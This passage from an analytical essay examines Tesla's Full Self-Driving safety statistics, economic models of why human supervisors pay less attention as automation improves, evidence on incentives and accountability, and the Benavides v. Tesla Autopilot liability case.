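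Differences in driving conditions could explain anything from a small part of FSD's reported highway advantage to all of it, and nobody outside Tesla has the data to determine how much. Suppose that FSD has no effect on safety, and that a tenth of hand-driven highway miles are in conditions ten times as dangerous as the rest, such as heavy rain at night. If drivers never use FSD in those conditions, its collision rate will be 47% lower than the manual rate, slightly more than the 45% that Tesla reports for highways. These assumptions are extreme. If the dangerous conditions were only three times as dangerous as the rest, the gap would be 17%.

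The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, raises this problem of "easy miles" along with several others:

- **Vehicle age.** The average American car is more than 12 years old and lacks safety features that new cars have. This undermines the comparison with the US average, but much less the one with other Teslas that have active safety features.
- **Drivers.** People who pay for FSD may be older, richer or more careful than other Tesla owners, and may live where the roads are better.
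- **The five-second window.** This is much shorter than the 30 seconds in NHTSA's reporting rule. If a driver takes over in a bad position and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving.
- **Missing crashes.** A very severe impact can destroy the equipment that reports it.

Koopman gives the comparison among Teslas too little weight in concluding that a fair comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous. FSD could be much more dangerous than manual driving only if hidden differences between the two kinds of driving more than cancelled a twofold advantage that appears on every type of road. A modest benefit, no effect and a modest harm all remain possible.

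The definition of a crash matters most when a comparison uses data from different sources. Tesla estimates the US average from a government sample of crashes in which at least one vehicle was towed, but counts its own collisions only when a restraint, such as an airbag, deployed. A car can need towing even if its airbags didn't deploy, so this method makes the average driver look worse. Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats*, an account of a Reuters investigation, reports that Tesla's statistics are inflated by a factor of three.

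Driverless cars show how large such effects can be. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the official reports on crashes of highly automated vehicles and judged that only 22% described something a person would, or might, have reported to the police. Comparing the raw count with police records of human drivers would therefore have made the automated cars look several times worse than they were.

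Seven former Tesla data labelers also told Reuters that they would not trust FSD to drive them (reprinted in Carrier Management, 2026). One said this was because they had all seen it fail. They know its failures better than most people do, but because their job included reviewing failures, they saw far more of them per mile than a driver does.

### When a more reliable car crashes more

Even a perfect comparison of FSD with manual driving would not show how the crash rate changes as the automation improves. A supervised car crashes when the automation gets into a situation where only the driver can prevent a crash, and the driver fails to do so. The rate of such crashes is the rate of these situations multiplied by the share in which the driver fails.

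The numbers below are invented to show how the car's reliability and the driver's attention interact. In the first row, the car needs the driver to intervene once every 1,000 miles, and the driver is alert and fails to do so 1% of the time. In the other rows, the car is ten times as reliable and the driver is less attentive, by varying amounts.

| Car needs a rescue every | Driver misses | Crash every |
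|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 1% | 100,000 miles |
| 10,000 miles | 5% | 200,000 miles |
| 10,000 miles | 10% | 100,000 miles |
| 10,000 miles | 20% | 50,000 miles |

If the better car needs a tenth as many rescues but its driver misses 20% of them instead of 1%, it crashes twice as often as the worse car. If its driver misses 10%, the two cars crash equally often. In general, improving the automation makes the car safer only if the share of rescues missed rises by a smaller factor than the number of rescues needed falls.

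A driver cannot miss more than 100% of rescues, which limits how bad this can get. A car that needs rescuing less than once every 100,000 miles will crash less often than the car in the first row, even if its driver is always asleep. The danger lies with the cars between these two, which are good enough for drivers to stop watching but still need them too often.

### Measuring rescues

No published figures show how often drivers of real cars prevent a crash that the automation would have had, partly because these rescues are hard to count. When AAA engineers tested five cars in heavy traffic, the automation failed to handle a situation once every 3.2 miles on average (AAA Mountain West Group, 2025). Most of these failures involved cars cutting in or poor lane centering, and few would have ended in a crash if the driver had done nothing. Counting takeovers would overstate rescues too, since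 drivers also take over to leave the highway or because they dislike how the car is driving.

A fall in takeovers can be hard to interpret. Tesla says that drivers switched FSD off less often in 2025 than in 2024, while collision rates rose slightly on highways and fell on other roads. FSD may have needed fewer interventions, and drivers may have stayed attentive enough for that improvement to reduce collisions on other roads. On highways, drivers may also have stopped noticing some of the situations in which they should have taken over. The highway increase could equally be due to chance or to the many new users who joined in 2025.

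To find out whether drivers miss a larger share of needed rescues as the car improves, a carmaker would have to simulate what the car would have done without each takeover. It could then add the takeovers that prevented a crash to the crashes a driver could have prevented, and divide the preventable crashes by that total to get the share missed. It would have to repeat this for each software version, and separately for drivers with one month and one year of experience. Outsiders usually can't even calculate crashes per mile. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* explains that automated-vehicle companies must report crashes to the government but generally don't have to disclose how far their vehicles travel.

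An experiment would answer the question about crashes more directly. Tesla can switch FSD on remotely, so it could give the software to a random half of a group of owners and count every crash in both halves for a year, whether or not the system was on. The result would then not be distorted by owners using FSD on easier roads or by careful drivers being more likely to buy it. At a rate of one major collision every two million miles, the experiment would need about 60,000 cars in each half, each driven 12,000 miles, to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction in major collisions. Tesla has more than three million cars in the United States.

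## How can a better machine give the human less reason to pay attention?

A more reliable car crashes less often only if its driver doesn't relax too much. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, give an economic reason to expect people to relax. Watching a machine takes effort, and that effort is useful only when the machine fails. If it fails less often, the same effort brings less benefit, so a person who weighs effort against benefit will watch less. They call this falling "asleep at the wheel", a metaphor for inattention that covers hiring managers as much as drivers.

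They conclude that an organization may do better to leave the final decision to a human even when a machine decides more accurately, and that it may do better with a machine that isn't the best available. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) still cites both conclusions. Dell'Acqua found some experimental support in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, where recruiters with a better AI assistant judged job applicants less accurately than recruiters with a worse one.

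### Formal and real authority

The model adapts an older one about bosses and subordinates. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who knows nothing about a proposal will usually approve it, because picking an alternative blindly would be riskier. She keeps formal authority, but the subordinate who wrote the proposal has real authority.

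In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss and her subordinate can both investigate which projects are worth doing. The more the boss finds out for herself, the more often she overrules the subordinate, and the less reason he has to investigate. If she gives him the right to decide, he investigates more, but she loses control over what he picks. Aghion and Tirole also show that a boss should take on more subordinates than she can supervise well, because being overloaded makes it believable that she won't interfere, while a promise to work less would not.

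Monitoring can give a driver more reason to pay attention while better automation in the same car gives him less. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes works like a tax inspector. When the inspector checks more returns, people cheat less, because everyone knows in advance what cheating is and the inspector is checking for it. A better steering system works like a boss who learns more about which project is best. The subordinate's own research then matters less, so he does less of it.

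In Athey and colleagues' model, a machine does the research instead of the boss. The machine never gets overloaded, so the boss can't use overload to encourage her subordinate. She can instead encourage him by giving him the right to decide or by installing a weaker machine.

### The model

The principal is the person or firm that needs the work done, such as a trucking company. The agent is the human who works for the principal, such as a truck driver. They face a decision with several options, and the principal and the agent value those options differently.

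| Option | Worth to the principal | Worth to the human |
|---|---|---|
| The principal's favorite | B | βb |
| The human's favorite | αB | b |
| A bad choice | A large loss | A large loss |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 |

The alignment parameters α and β are above 0 and at most 1. If α is 1, the principal likes the human's favorite as much as her own. If β is 1, the human likes the principal's favorite as much as his own. In the paper's example, a trucker may want to drive too fast or go through a friend's town for lunch, which makes α less than 1. But he may handle an unusual street layout at roadworks better than the machine, so the company has a reason to want his effort.

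At the start, nobody knows which option is which. The human chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, and learns the value of every option with probability e. The effort costs him g(e), and each further bit of effort costs more than the last. The machine learns the values with probability E, its capability, and this costs nothing extra. Everyone knows E. Events then follow in this order:

1. The principal gives decision authority, the right to make the final choice, to the human or the machine.
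2. The human chooses how much effort to make.
3. Whichever of the two lacks authority reports what it has learned, and the other can verify the report.
4. Whichever has authority chooses an option.

A human with authority who knows the values picks his own favorite option, while a machine with authority and the same information picks the principal's. If only the other side has this information, the one with authority accepts its recommendation, because that is better than doing nothing. If neither side has it, the one with authority does nothing, because a blind choice is too dangerous. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives four payoffs.

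| Who decides | Principal's payoff | Human's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Human | eαB + (1 − e)EB | eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e) |
| Machine | EB + (1 − E)eαB | Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e) |

When the human decides, he knows the values with probability e and picks the option worth αB to the principal. With probability 1 − e he doesn't know them, but the machine may have learned them, and then the principal gets B. When the machine decides, the human's knowledge matters only if the machine has learned nothing. Only the human bears the burden of effort, so the principal would like him to make more effort than he wants to.

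### Why effort falls as the machine improves

The human increases his effort until a little more would cost him as much as it brings. Differentiating his two payoffs with respect to e gives that point, where g′(e) is the cost of a little more effort:

- (1 − Eβ)b = g′(e) when the human decides
- (1 − E)b = g′(e) when the machine decides

The left side is what the human gains by knowing the values. If the machine decides, his knowledge helps only when the machine has failed to learn the values, which happens with probability 1 − E, and he then gains b. If he decides himself, he also gains b in those cases. In the remaining cases, the machine would have recommended an option worth βb to him, so he gains the difference, (1 − β)b. His expected gain when he decides himself is therefore (1 − E)b + E(1 − β)b, which equals (1 − Eβ)b.

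Both left sides shrink as E rises, so the human makes less effort whoever decides. He makes at least as much effort with authority as without it, because Eβ can't be larger than E. The difference depends on how strongly he disagrees with the machine. If β is 1, the two conditions are identical, and authority has no effect on effort. In this model, people with the right to decide try harder only because they dislike what they would otherwise get.

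A human who behaves this way watches as closely as his own incentives warrant, so he isn't complacent. Moray and Inagaki defended operators who rarely check a reliable machine on the same grounds. But his principal may still be worse off as a result.

The effort condition also shows how large the human's stake must be to keep him watching. Suppose that g(e) = e²/2, so that g′(e) = e, and that the machine decides. To keep effort at 0.5, the stake b must equal 0.5/(1 − E), which is 5 when the machine succeeds 90% of the time and 50 when it succeeds 99% of the time.

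Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved a general version of this for people who check an AI's answers. If pay depends only on the final answers and rises in proportion to the number correct, then as the AI's error rate p falls, the expected pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. More complex rules based on accuracy can slow this growth, but the pay still rises without limit as p approaches zero. An employer can avoid the problem by planting wrong answers and paying a bonus for catching them, because the reward for effort then depends on how many are planted.

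Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes related work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who named the problem the "human-AI contracting paradox". As the cost of keeping people vigilant rises, a firm may delay adopting the better AI, let it work unsupervised and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable AI.

### When the principal is worse off with a better machine

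With the same cost function, the human's effort under machine authority is (1 − E)b. Substituting this into the principal's payoff and dividing by B gives E + αb(1 − E)². The first term is the payoff from the machine alone, and the second is what the human adds. The second term shrinks with the square of 1 − E because, with a better machine, there are fewer failures for the human to rescue and he is less likely to rescue each one.

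Take a perfectly aligned human, with α = 1, and set b at 0.6.

| Machine's capability E | Human's effort, or share of failures rescued | Principal's payoff divided by B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.600 |
| 1/6 | 50% | 0.583 |
| 1/3 | 40% | 0.600 |
| 0.9 | 6% | 0.906 |

A machine that succeeds one time in six makes the principal slightly worse off than having no machine. One that succeeds one time in three makes her neither better nor worse off, because the human's reduced effort cancels the machine's whole benefit. One that succeeds nine times in ten (E = 0.9) makes her much better off, although the human then rescues only 6% of the machine's failures.

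The loss in this example is small and occurs only with a poor machine. In general, with this cost function, a better machine can hurt the principal only if αb is more than one half and the machine's capability is below 1 − 1/(2αb), which is never above one half. A strong machine may be worth having even if its supervisor is nearly useless.

Other cost functions give other limits. Athey and colleagues prove that the principal always gains from a better machine if α is low enough, because she then has little use for the human's choices, or if effort doesn't respond too strongly. The second condition holds if g′(e) is no larger than g″(e)(1 − e), where g″ measures how quickly the cost of further effort rises. In the example, this requires effort to be at most one half, which is why the lowest payoff in the table comes at 50%. The principal can lose from a better machine even when she and the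 human want the same thing, as they do here, because only he bears the cost of the effort.

E combines how often an AI works with how much it contributes when it does. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) separate the two, holding the first constant while improving the second. People respond by making less effort, and that effort is missing when the AI fails. Average output can fall as a result if extra input loses its value faster and faster as total input grows. For cars, this suggests looking closely at updates that make the steering smoother but leave rare failures as frequent as before.

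Aouad and colleagues also model a slower effect. People in their model build skill through effort, so an AI that saves effort now can leave them less skilled later. Output can eventually fall as a result, even though the AI helps at every given level of skill. Bainbridge had a similar worry about operators who no longer run the plant by hand. Athey and colleagues leave this effect out, since their human makes one decision and never gets better or worse at it.

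### Should the human or the machine decide?

Machine authority avoids the human's detours, but the human tries harder when he decides. Call his effort h when he decides and m when the machine does. Comparing the principal's two payoffs shows that she should let the machine decide if

α(1 − E)m ≥ (α − E)h.

If E is at least as large as α, the right side is zero or negative and the machine should always decide. Putting even a fully informed human in charge then gains the principal nothing, because the human's favorite is worth no more to the principal than what an imperfect machine achieves on average. If E is smaller than α, who should decide depends on how much more effort the human makes when he is in charge.

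Suppose that b = 1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2. The principal gains nearly as much from the human's favorite option as from her own, but the human gains little from hers. He therefore has a strong reason to find out the values himself when he has authority.

| Machine's capability E | h | Payoff if the human decides | m | Payoff if the machine decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.864 | 0.70 | 0.741 |
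| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.884 | 0.20 | 0.836 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.910 | 0.05 | 0.952 |

Payoffs are again divided by B. At E = 0.3, the human should clearly decide. The machine becomes the better choice at a capability of about 0.886, just below α. Below that capability, the principal would be better off with no machine, because the human would then make full effort with b = 1 and earn her 0.9.

A special case in the January 2020 working paper conflicts with these results. It uses the cost function g(e) = e^(1+γ)/(1+γ), where a high γ means that effort responds little to incentives. The effort conditions then imply that h/m equals ((1 − Eβ)/(1 − E))^(1/γ). The working paper instead prints ((1 − E)/(1 − Eβ))^γ, which inverts the fraction and can never exceed 1, although the paper has just shown that h is at least as large as m. At γ = 1, the printed condition reduces to αβ ≤ 1, which is always true.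 This would imply that the machine should also decide whenever E is below α, but the first row of the table is a counterexample.

Correcting the ratio also reverses the working paper's conclusion about γ. The paper recommends machine authority as long as γ is not too high, but under the corrected condition, machine authority is better when γ is high. This makes sense because effort hardly responds to incentives when γ is high, so giving the human authority does little to motivate him. The error does not affect the general comparison or the effort conditions.

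### Four types of AI

Athey and colleagues sort machines by who should decide and whether the principal wants the best machine she can get.

| Type | Who decides | Best machine wanted? | When it suits the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Machine | Yes | The machine is nearly perfect and has little bias |
| Augmentation | Human | Yes | The machine is fairly weak, the human is well aligned, and his effort responds little to the machine |
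| Unreliable | Machine | No | The machine is fairly strong and the human poorly aligned, but his effort still matters and responds strongly |
| Antagonistic | Human | No | The machine is fairly weak and the human well aligned, but his effort responds strongly |

Replacement AI is the simplest case. The machine does nearly everything, and the principal no longer needs the human, so she can ignore the machine's effect on him.

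The last example becomes a case of augmentation AI if b is 0.4 instead of 1. Even without a machine, the human then makes much less effort, and the principal gets 0.36. With a machine of capability 0.3 and the human in charge, the principal gets about 0.526. The human's effort falls only slightly, from 0.40 to 0.376, and the machine covers many of the cases he would have missed anyway.

The argument for unreliable AI is that a machine that sometimes fails keeps its human partner alert. In the paper's example, the payoff E + αb(1 − E)² either rises throughout as E increases or falls and then rises, so it is always highest at one end of the range. A principal who can choose any capability up to some technical limit should therefore take either the best machine or none. The example thus has no "sweet spot" of the kind described by Miller (2020), an article for Stanford's business school based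 on an interview with Athey, where the machine makes bad decisions often enough to keep the human alert. A machine of intermediate quality can be the best choice only if the cost of effort takes a different form, for example if there is a limit to how attentive anyone can be.

Antagonistic AI makes choices that the human dislikes. Athey and colleagues model it as a machine that recommends the principal's favorite option only part of the time, and otherwise recommends a biased option that is worse for both the principal and the human. When the human has authority, he works harder to find a better option because he might otherwise end up with the biased one. When the machine has authority, the bias doesn't affect his effort, because he can influence the decision only when the machine has nothing to recommend.

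The benefit can be considerable. Suppose α = β = 0.9, b = 0.8 and E = 0.4, with the human in charge. Without a machine, the principal gets 0.72. An unbiased machine lowers her payoff to 0.656, because the human relies on it and his effort drops from 0.80 to 0.51. If the machine instead always recommends an option worth 0.8B to the principal but only 0.1b to the human, his effort recovers to 0.77 and her payoff rises to 0.765, more than she gets with the unbiased machine or with none.

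Athey's example of antagonism, as Miller recounts it, involves hiring managers who prefer applicants like themselves. They are happy with an AI trained on their own past choices. An unbiased AI annoys them, so they read every application to make a case for the person they prefer. This is the effort the model predicts, but if the firm wanted to stop them from discriminating, it works against that goal. Letting the AI overrule them would reduce the bias but leave the managers unmotivated.

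### A private driver is partly his own principal

The trucker in the paper works for someone else. Most people who supervise partial automation drive their own cars, so they bear both the effort of watching and much of the loss from a crash. This removes part of the conflict the model depends on.

In the example with b = 0.6, let β also be 1, so that the human and the principal agree completely. When the machine's capability rises from 0 to 1/6, the principal's payoff falls from 0.600 to 0.583, but the human's payoff, counting his effort, rises from 0.18 to 0.225. He accepts a slightly worse result because it saves him a lot of work. A driver who knew how reliable his car was, and who was the only person at risk, could make the same trade without being mistaken.

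But other people are at risk too, like the three who died in San Antonio and Philadelphia. A driver who thinks only of himself ignores harm to them when he decides how closely to watch. The model of Athey and colleagues also leaves this harm out, since it includes payoffs only for the principal and the human.

*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) studies how to divide liability between an AI's maker, who chooses its accuracy and price, and a user whose reliance on it may harm third parties. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2019) simulates traffic with both kinds of vehicle. In the simulation, human drivers took less care around automated cars than around other human drivers, because the automated cars were more careful.

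The best choice of who has authority is also different in a car. A Level 2 driver has formal authority, since he can take the wheel. But when he isn't watching, he approves whatever the car does, much like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed boss, so the car has real authority. Under the model, reminding him that he is in charge is unlikely to help, because authority raises effort only when the human dislikes the machine's choices, and a driver and his car's maker both want the car to stay in its lane and hit nothing. When β is close to 1, having the final say gives the driver almost no extra reason to watch.

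### Silent failures and high stakes

In the model, a machine that hasn't learned the values recommends nothing, and if the human hasn't learned them either, the worst result is that nothing happens. This resembles a car that detects its limits and can stop safely. In a silent failure, the car keeps driving without detecting that it has reached its limits. It is then unsafe for the driver to do nothing, because at highway speed the car will hit whatever is ahead.

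If the model includes a loss k to the driver when he misses a failure, catching one is worth b + k to him, and his effort satisfies (1 − E)(b + k) = g′(e). The higher stakes give him a stronger reason to watch, but his effort still falls as the car improves. A very good car can now leave the principal worse off, whereas only a poor one could when the stakes were low.

Suppose that b + k = 1,000, the cost of effort is again e²/2, and no driver can catch more than 95% of failures. These numbers are invented, but the share of failures caught follows from them.

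| Car fails once in | Share the driver catches | Crashes per million situations |
|---|---|---|
| 500 situations | 95% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 50 |
| 2,000 | 50% | 250 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 90 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 10 |

Until the car fails in only about one in 1,000 situations, the driver watches as closely as he can, so improving the car reduces crashes. Beyond that point he starts to relax, and halving the failure rate makes crashes five times as frequent. Crashes fall below their earlier level only when failures become much rarer. If the best car engineers could build failed once in 10,000 situations, a principal who wanted the fewest crashes would still prefer the one that fails once in 1,000. The driver would prefer the more reliable car, because it saves him far more effort than it adds in risk.

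The result depends heavily on how quickly attention becomes harder to sustain. If the burden of further effort is instead e/(1 − e), which rises steeply as attention approaches perfection, the driver still relaxes as the car improves, but never fast enough to cause more crashes. Nobody has measured this burden for real drivers, so the model shows that better automation can cause more crashes, but not whether it does in any car on sale.

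### Attention is only partly a choice

Drivers seem to choose how closely to watch, at least to some extent. In the studies that Kotseruba and Tsotsos reviewed, drivers using automation were less distracted when traffic or visibility got worse, as we would expect if they watch more closely when a failure is more likely. Drivers who were motivated or told to watch the traffic were also more aware of it than they would have been while driving by hand.

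The human in the model sets his effort once, before he knows the situation, whereas a driver can keep adjusting his. Being able to adjust can help a great deal if the driver can tell where the car is weak. In the example with α = 1 and b = 0.6, suppose the machine succeeds half the time. If its failures can come anywhere, the principal's payoff is 0.65. If the machine always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the other half, and the human knows which are which, he can make no effort on the first half and an effort of 0.6 on the second. The payoff is then 0.80 for the same average reliability. Knowledge at Wharton likewise advises firms to prefer AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. A driver can't adjust this way for a car stopped on a clear road, because nothing warns him that the automation may fail there.

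The model also assumes that everyone knows E. In practice, drivers act on what they believe about their car, and a private owner can't learn the rate of rare failures from experience. If a machine succeeds 90% of the time but the driver believes it succeeds 99% of the time, his effort under machine authority falls to a tenth of what it would be if he knew the true rate. Accurate information would correct this mistake, but a driver who already knows the true rate and still doesn't watch needs a stronger reason to do so.

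The model also has trouble explaining a flight simulation by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, in which volunteers caught far more of the malfunctions that the automatic routine missed when its reliability varied than when it was constant. With the cost function e²/2, effort changes linearly with E, so the model, which has no term for how predictable a machine is, predicts about the same average effort in both cases.

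Drivers don't choose some of their lapses. The University of Sydney's *Automated vehicles may encourage a new breed of distracted drivers* (2018) points out that people find it hard to keep attending to the road for long when the car drives itself. Mackworth's volunteers missed more signals after half an hour although they were trying to catch them, and a driver who falls asleep can't respond to any incentive until he wakes. A tired driver may be unable to watch the road however much is at stake, whereas in the model a large enough stake always produces more effort.

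This weakens the case for deliberately making automation worse. In the table above, the car that fails once in 1,000 situations is safer than the one that fails once in 10,000 only if its drivers catch more than 91% of its failures. If they caught 80%, perhaps because some were drowsy, it would have 200 crashes per million situations instead of 50. The better car would have at most 100, even if its driver never watched. A carmaker that left real steering errors in its software to keep drivers alert could not undo the ones they missed, whereas an employer who plants wrong answers among data-labeling tasks knows the right answers and can correct whatever the workers miss.

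## Do rewards, penalties and liability keep people attentive?

In the economic model, people watch a machine less closely as it improves, and more closely when they have more to lose. An employer or a legislature could therefore try to increase attention without changing the machine, by raising the stakes through bonuses, accountability or damages. The most direct test of whether people make less effort when the machine is better involves recruiters rather than drivers.

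### Recruiters with a better or worse AI

Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to screen 44 applications each for a software job and judge the applicants only on math ability. He built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' math skills, so he could check every decision against a real score. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

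Dell'Acqua randomly divided the recruiters into four groups. One group had no AI. The others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and he told each group how accurate its AI was. The recruiters got feedback on the first 12 applications, eight of which they judged with the AI's help. The results come from the other 32, which they judged without feedback. The recruiters had to click buttons to open the sections of an application, so he could count their clicks as well as measure how long they took.

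The table adds Dell'Acqua's adjusted differences between the groups to the average for recruiters without AI. It leaves out 19 people who failed an attention check. The score out of 10 combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it.

| Accuracy of the AI | Time per application | Clicks per application | Correct decisions | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20.2 s | 8.1 | 72.3% | 7.08 |
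| 75% | 30.2 s | 8.7 | 75.4% | 7.37 |
| 85% | 18.8 s | 8.2 | 74.4% | 7.16 |
| Over 99% | 18.8 s | 8.1 | 84.8% | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent over 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The evidence that they also made better decisions is much weaker. If the quality of the AI made no difference, a gap in correct decisions at least this large would still occur about half the time. For the score out of 10, the figure is 5 or 6%, depending on the statistical controls. The difference in clicks could also easily be due to chance.

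The time recruiters spent on each application also only partly fits the theory. If people relax because a machine does some of the work, recruiters with no AI should have tried hardest. But they spent about as long on an application as recruiters with the 85% AI, and ten seconds less than those with the 75% AI. Perhaps doubtful advice takes time to check. If so, the longer times are due to the weaker AI creating work rather than the better one making people lazy.

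Recruiters with the better AI still rejected its advice on about 26% of applications, so they were not especially passive either. Because each decision was a yes or a no, a rejection was correct exactly when the AI's advice was wrong. Their final accuracy was 74%, which implies that only about three in ten of their rejections were correct. Recruiters with the weaker AI rejected its advice on 47% of applications, and about half of those rejections were correct.

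A recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the better AI would have scored about 85%. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, concludes that firms should take recruiters off simple prediction tasks like this one. He also notes that the instructions described the two AIs differently, for example as making "a few mistakes" or "some mistakes", so the wording may have mattered more than the AIs' accuracy. He doubts that the difference in recruiters' accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the difference in the time they spent.

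Supervising a car differs from screening job applications. Recruiters working alone did worse than either imperfect AI, whereas a driver who looks up can often see a stopped car that the sensors have missed. The website also showed recruiters every application and waited for an answer, but a driver gets no such prompt when the automation fails silently. The experiment supports the prediction that people spend less time checking a machine they believe is better, but only weakly supports the claim that the final result gets worse. All four groups had the same bonus, so the experiment can't show whether a larger one would have helped.

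### Accountability and pay

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for relying on an automated cue instead of checking for oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, as happens to a driver when the automation fails silently. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong advice even though other information contradicts it.

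In a 2000 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found less automation bias among people who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability, cites the experiment as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but adds that researchers have mostly studied accountability between people, and much less in work with machines.

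Professionals responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of airliners with computerized cockpits fly simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect, perhaps because airline pilots already answer for their flying at work. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. The researchers looked for this pattern only after the experiment, and it may reflect that careful pilots feel accountable.

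Money has a similarly mixed effect on tasks that require sustained watching. In 2016 Michael Esterman and colleagues gave people a demanding ten-minute attention task in which they could keep up to $18. In one version, every error cost a little money, and performance declined over the ten minutes as it usually does. In the other, people lost the whole $18 if they got one particular target wrong, and that target always came near the end. Performance declined less in this version, especially among people who did it second. The group had earlier found that rewards paid throughout a task raised overall performance but did not slow its decline.

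The second version is encouraging because a crash is also a large loss that a single error can cause. But ten minutes is short, and a supervising driver has no reason to expect a dangerous event on any particular trip.

The threat of damages is also weak from day to day because crashes are rare. At Tesla's reported rate for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), one major collision every six million miles, a driver who covers 30 miles a day would have one about every 200,000 days. If each collision cost him $1 million in damages, perfect attention would save him at most $5 a day on average, and less if the car improved. Many people would give up $5 a day to read their messages. The driver's own life is worth far more to him than $1 million, but the loss of it is equally rare and as easy to disregard.

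### Lapses that a penalty can prevent

How well any incentive works also depends on what kind of lapse it is meant to prevent.

| Lapse | Can the driver avoid it at the time? | Earlier choice that might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up a phone | Yes | Putting the phone out of reach |
| Falling asleep | Not once drowsy enough | Not setting out tired, or stopping to rest |
| Daydreaming | Only after noticing it | Taking breaks |
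| Waiting for the car to brake | Yes, but the driver sees no need to | Learning what the car can't detect |

Penalties are best suited to phone use, because drivers know they are doing it and can stop. They can also discourage people from setting out tired. A driver who waits for the car to brake is already risking his life. He waits because he mistakenly expects it to brake, so adding a penalty helps only if it leads him to learn more about the car beforehand.

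Another problem with penalizing daydreaming is that nobody can reliably observe it. If a driver is penalized only when a camera detects him looking away, he has a reason to watch the road but not to think about it.

### Who is liable when the driver fails to intervene?

A Level 2 driver who fails to watch the road and hurts someone is normally liable for negligence, like any other driver. The carmaker can also be liable if a defect in the car was a substantial cause of the injury.

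The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out two tests Florida courts use to decide whether a design is defective. Neither requires a product that can't hurt anyone. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a way the maker could reasonably foresee. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting that alternative made the product unreasonably dangerous.

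Investigators and researchers have warned for years that drivers supervising partial automation become inattentive, so a maker can hardly claim that it could not "reasonably foresee" this. The first test also gives makers a reason not to oversell a system, because advertising can raise consumers' expectations.

Until recently, Tesla had some success in blaming drivers. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared the company, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. In the next case, however, the victims were outside the Tesla and had done nothing wrong.

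### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Autopilot toward a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, a few miles from his home. Autopilot would go no faster than 45 mph on that road, but he was pressing the accelerator and going 62. About a minute before the crash, the car displayed a message that its cruise control would not brake while he pressed the pedal. Then he dropped his phone and reached to the floor for it.

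The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee admitted that if he had been watching, he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which takes 11 seconds to cover at 62 mph.

The car's software had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but the car did not brake or sound a warning. Tesla said its emergency braking was designed for a vehicle ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a parked one. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had switched emergency braking off.

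In the three months McGee had owned the car, he had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shuts off for the rest of the drive because the driver is inattentive. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and turning Autopilot on again. He had already had one strikeout on the day of the crash. These penalties were far more frequent than any lawsuit, but he needed only a brief stop to get Autopilot back.

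McGee knew his duty but was wrong about what would happen if he neglected it. He testified that he understood the car was not self-driving, that it would not stop for signs or lights, and that detecting them was his job. But he also testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reports that he admitted trusting the technology too much.

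The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had encouraged this. The owner's manual said Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee use it on a two-lane country road. They also said the car did too little to check that he was paying attention. Causation was a weak point in their case, because their expert Mary Cummings conceded that nobody could know whether McGee would have reached for his phone without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign in cars without it. But reaching for the floor is more obviously dangerous when the car isn't steering itself. Judge Beth Bloom ruled that there was enough evidence for a jury to decide.

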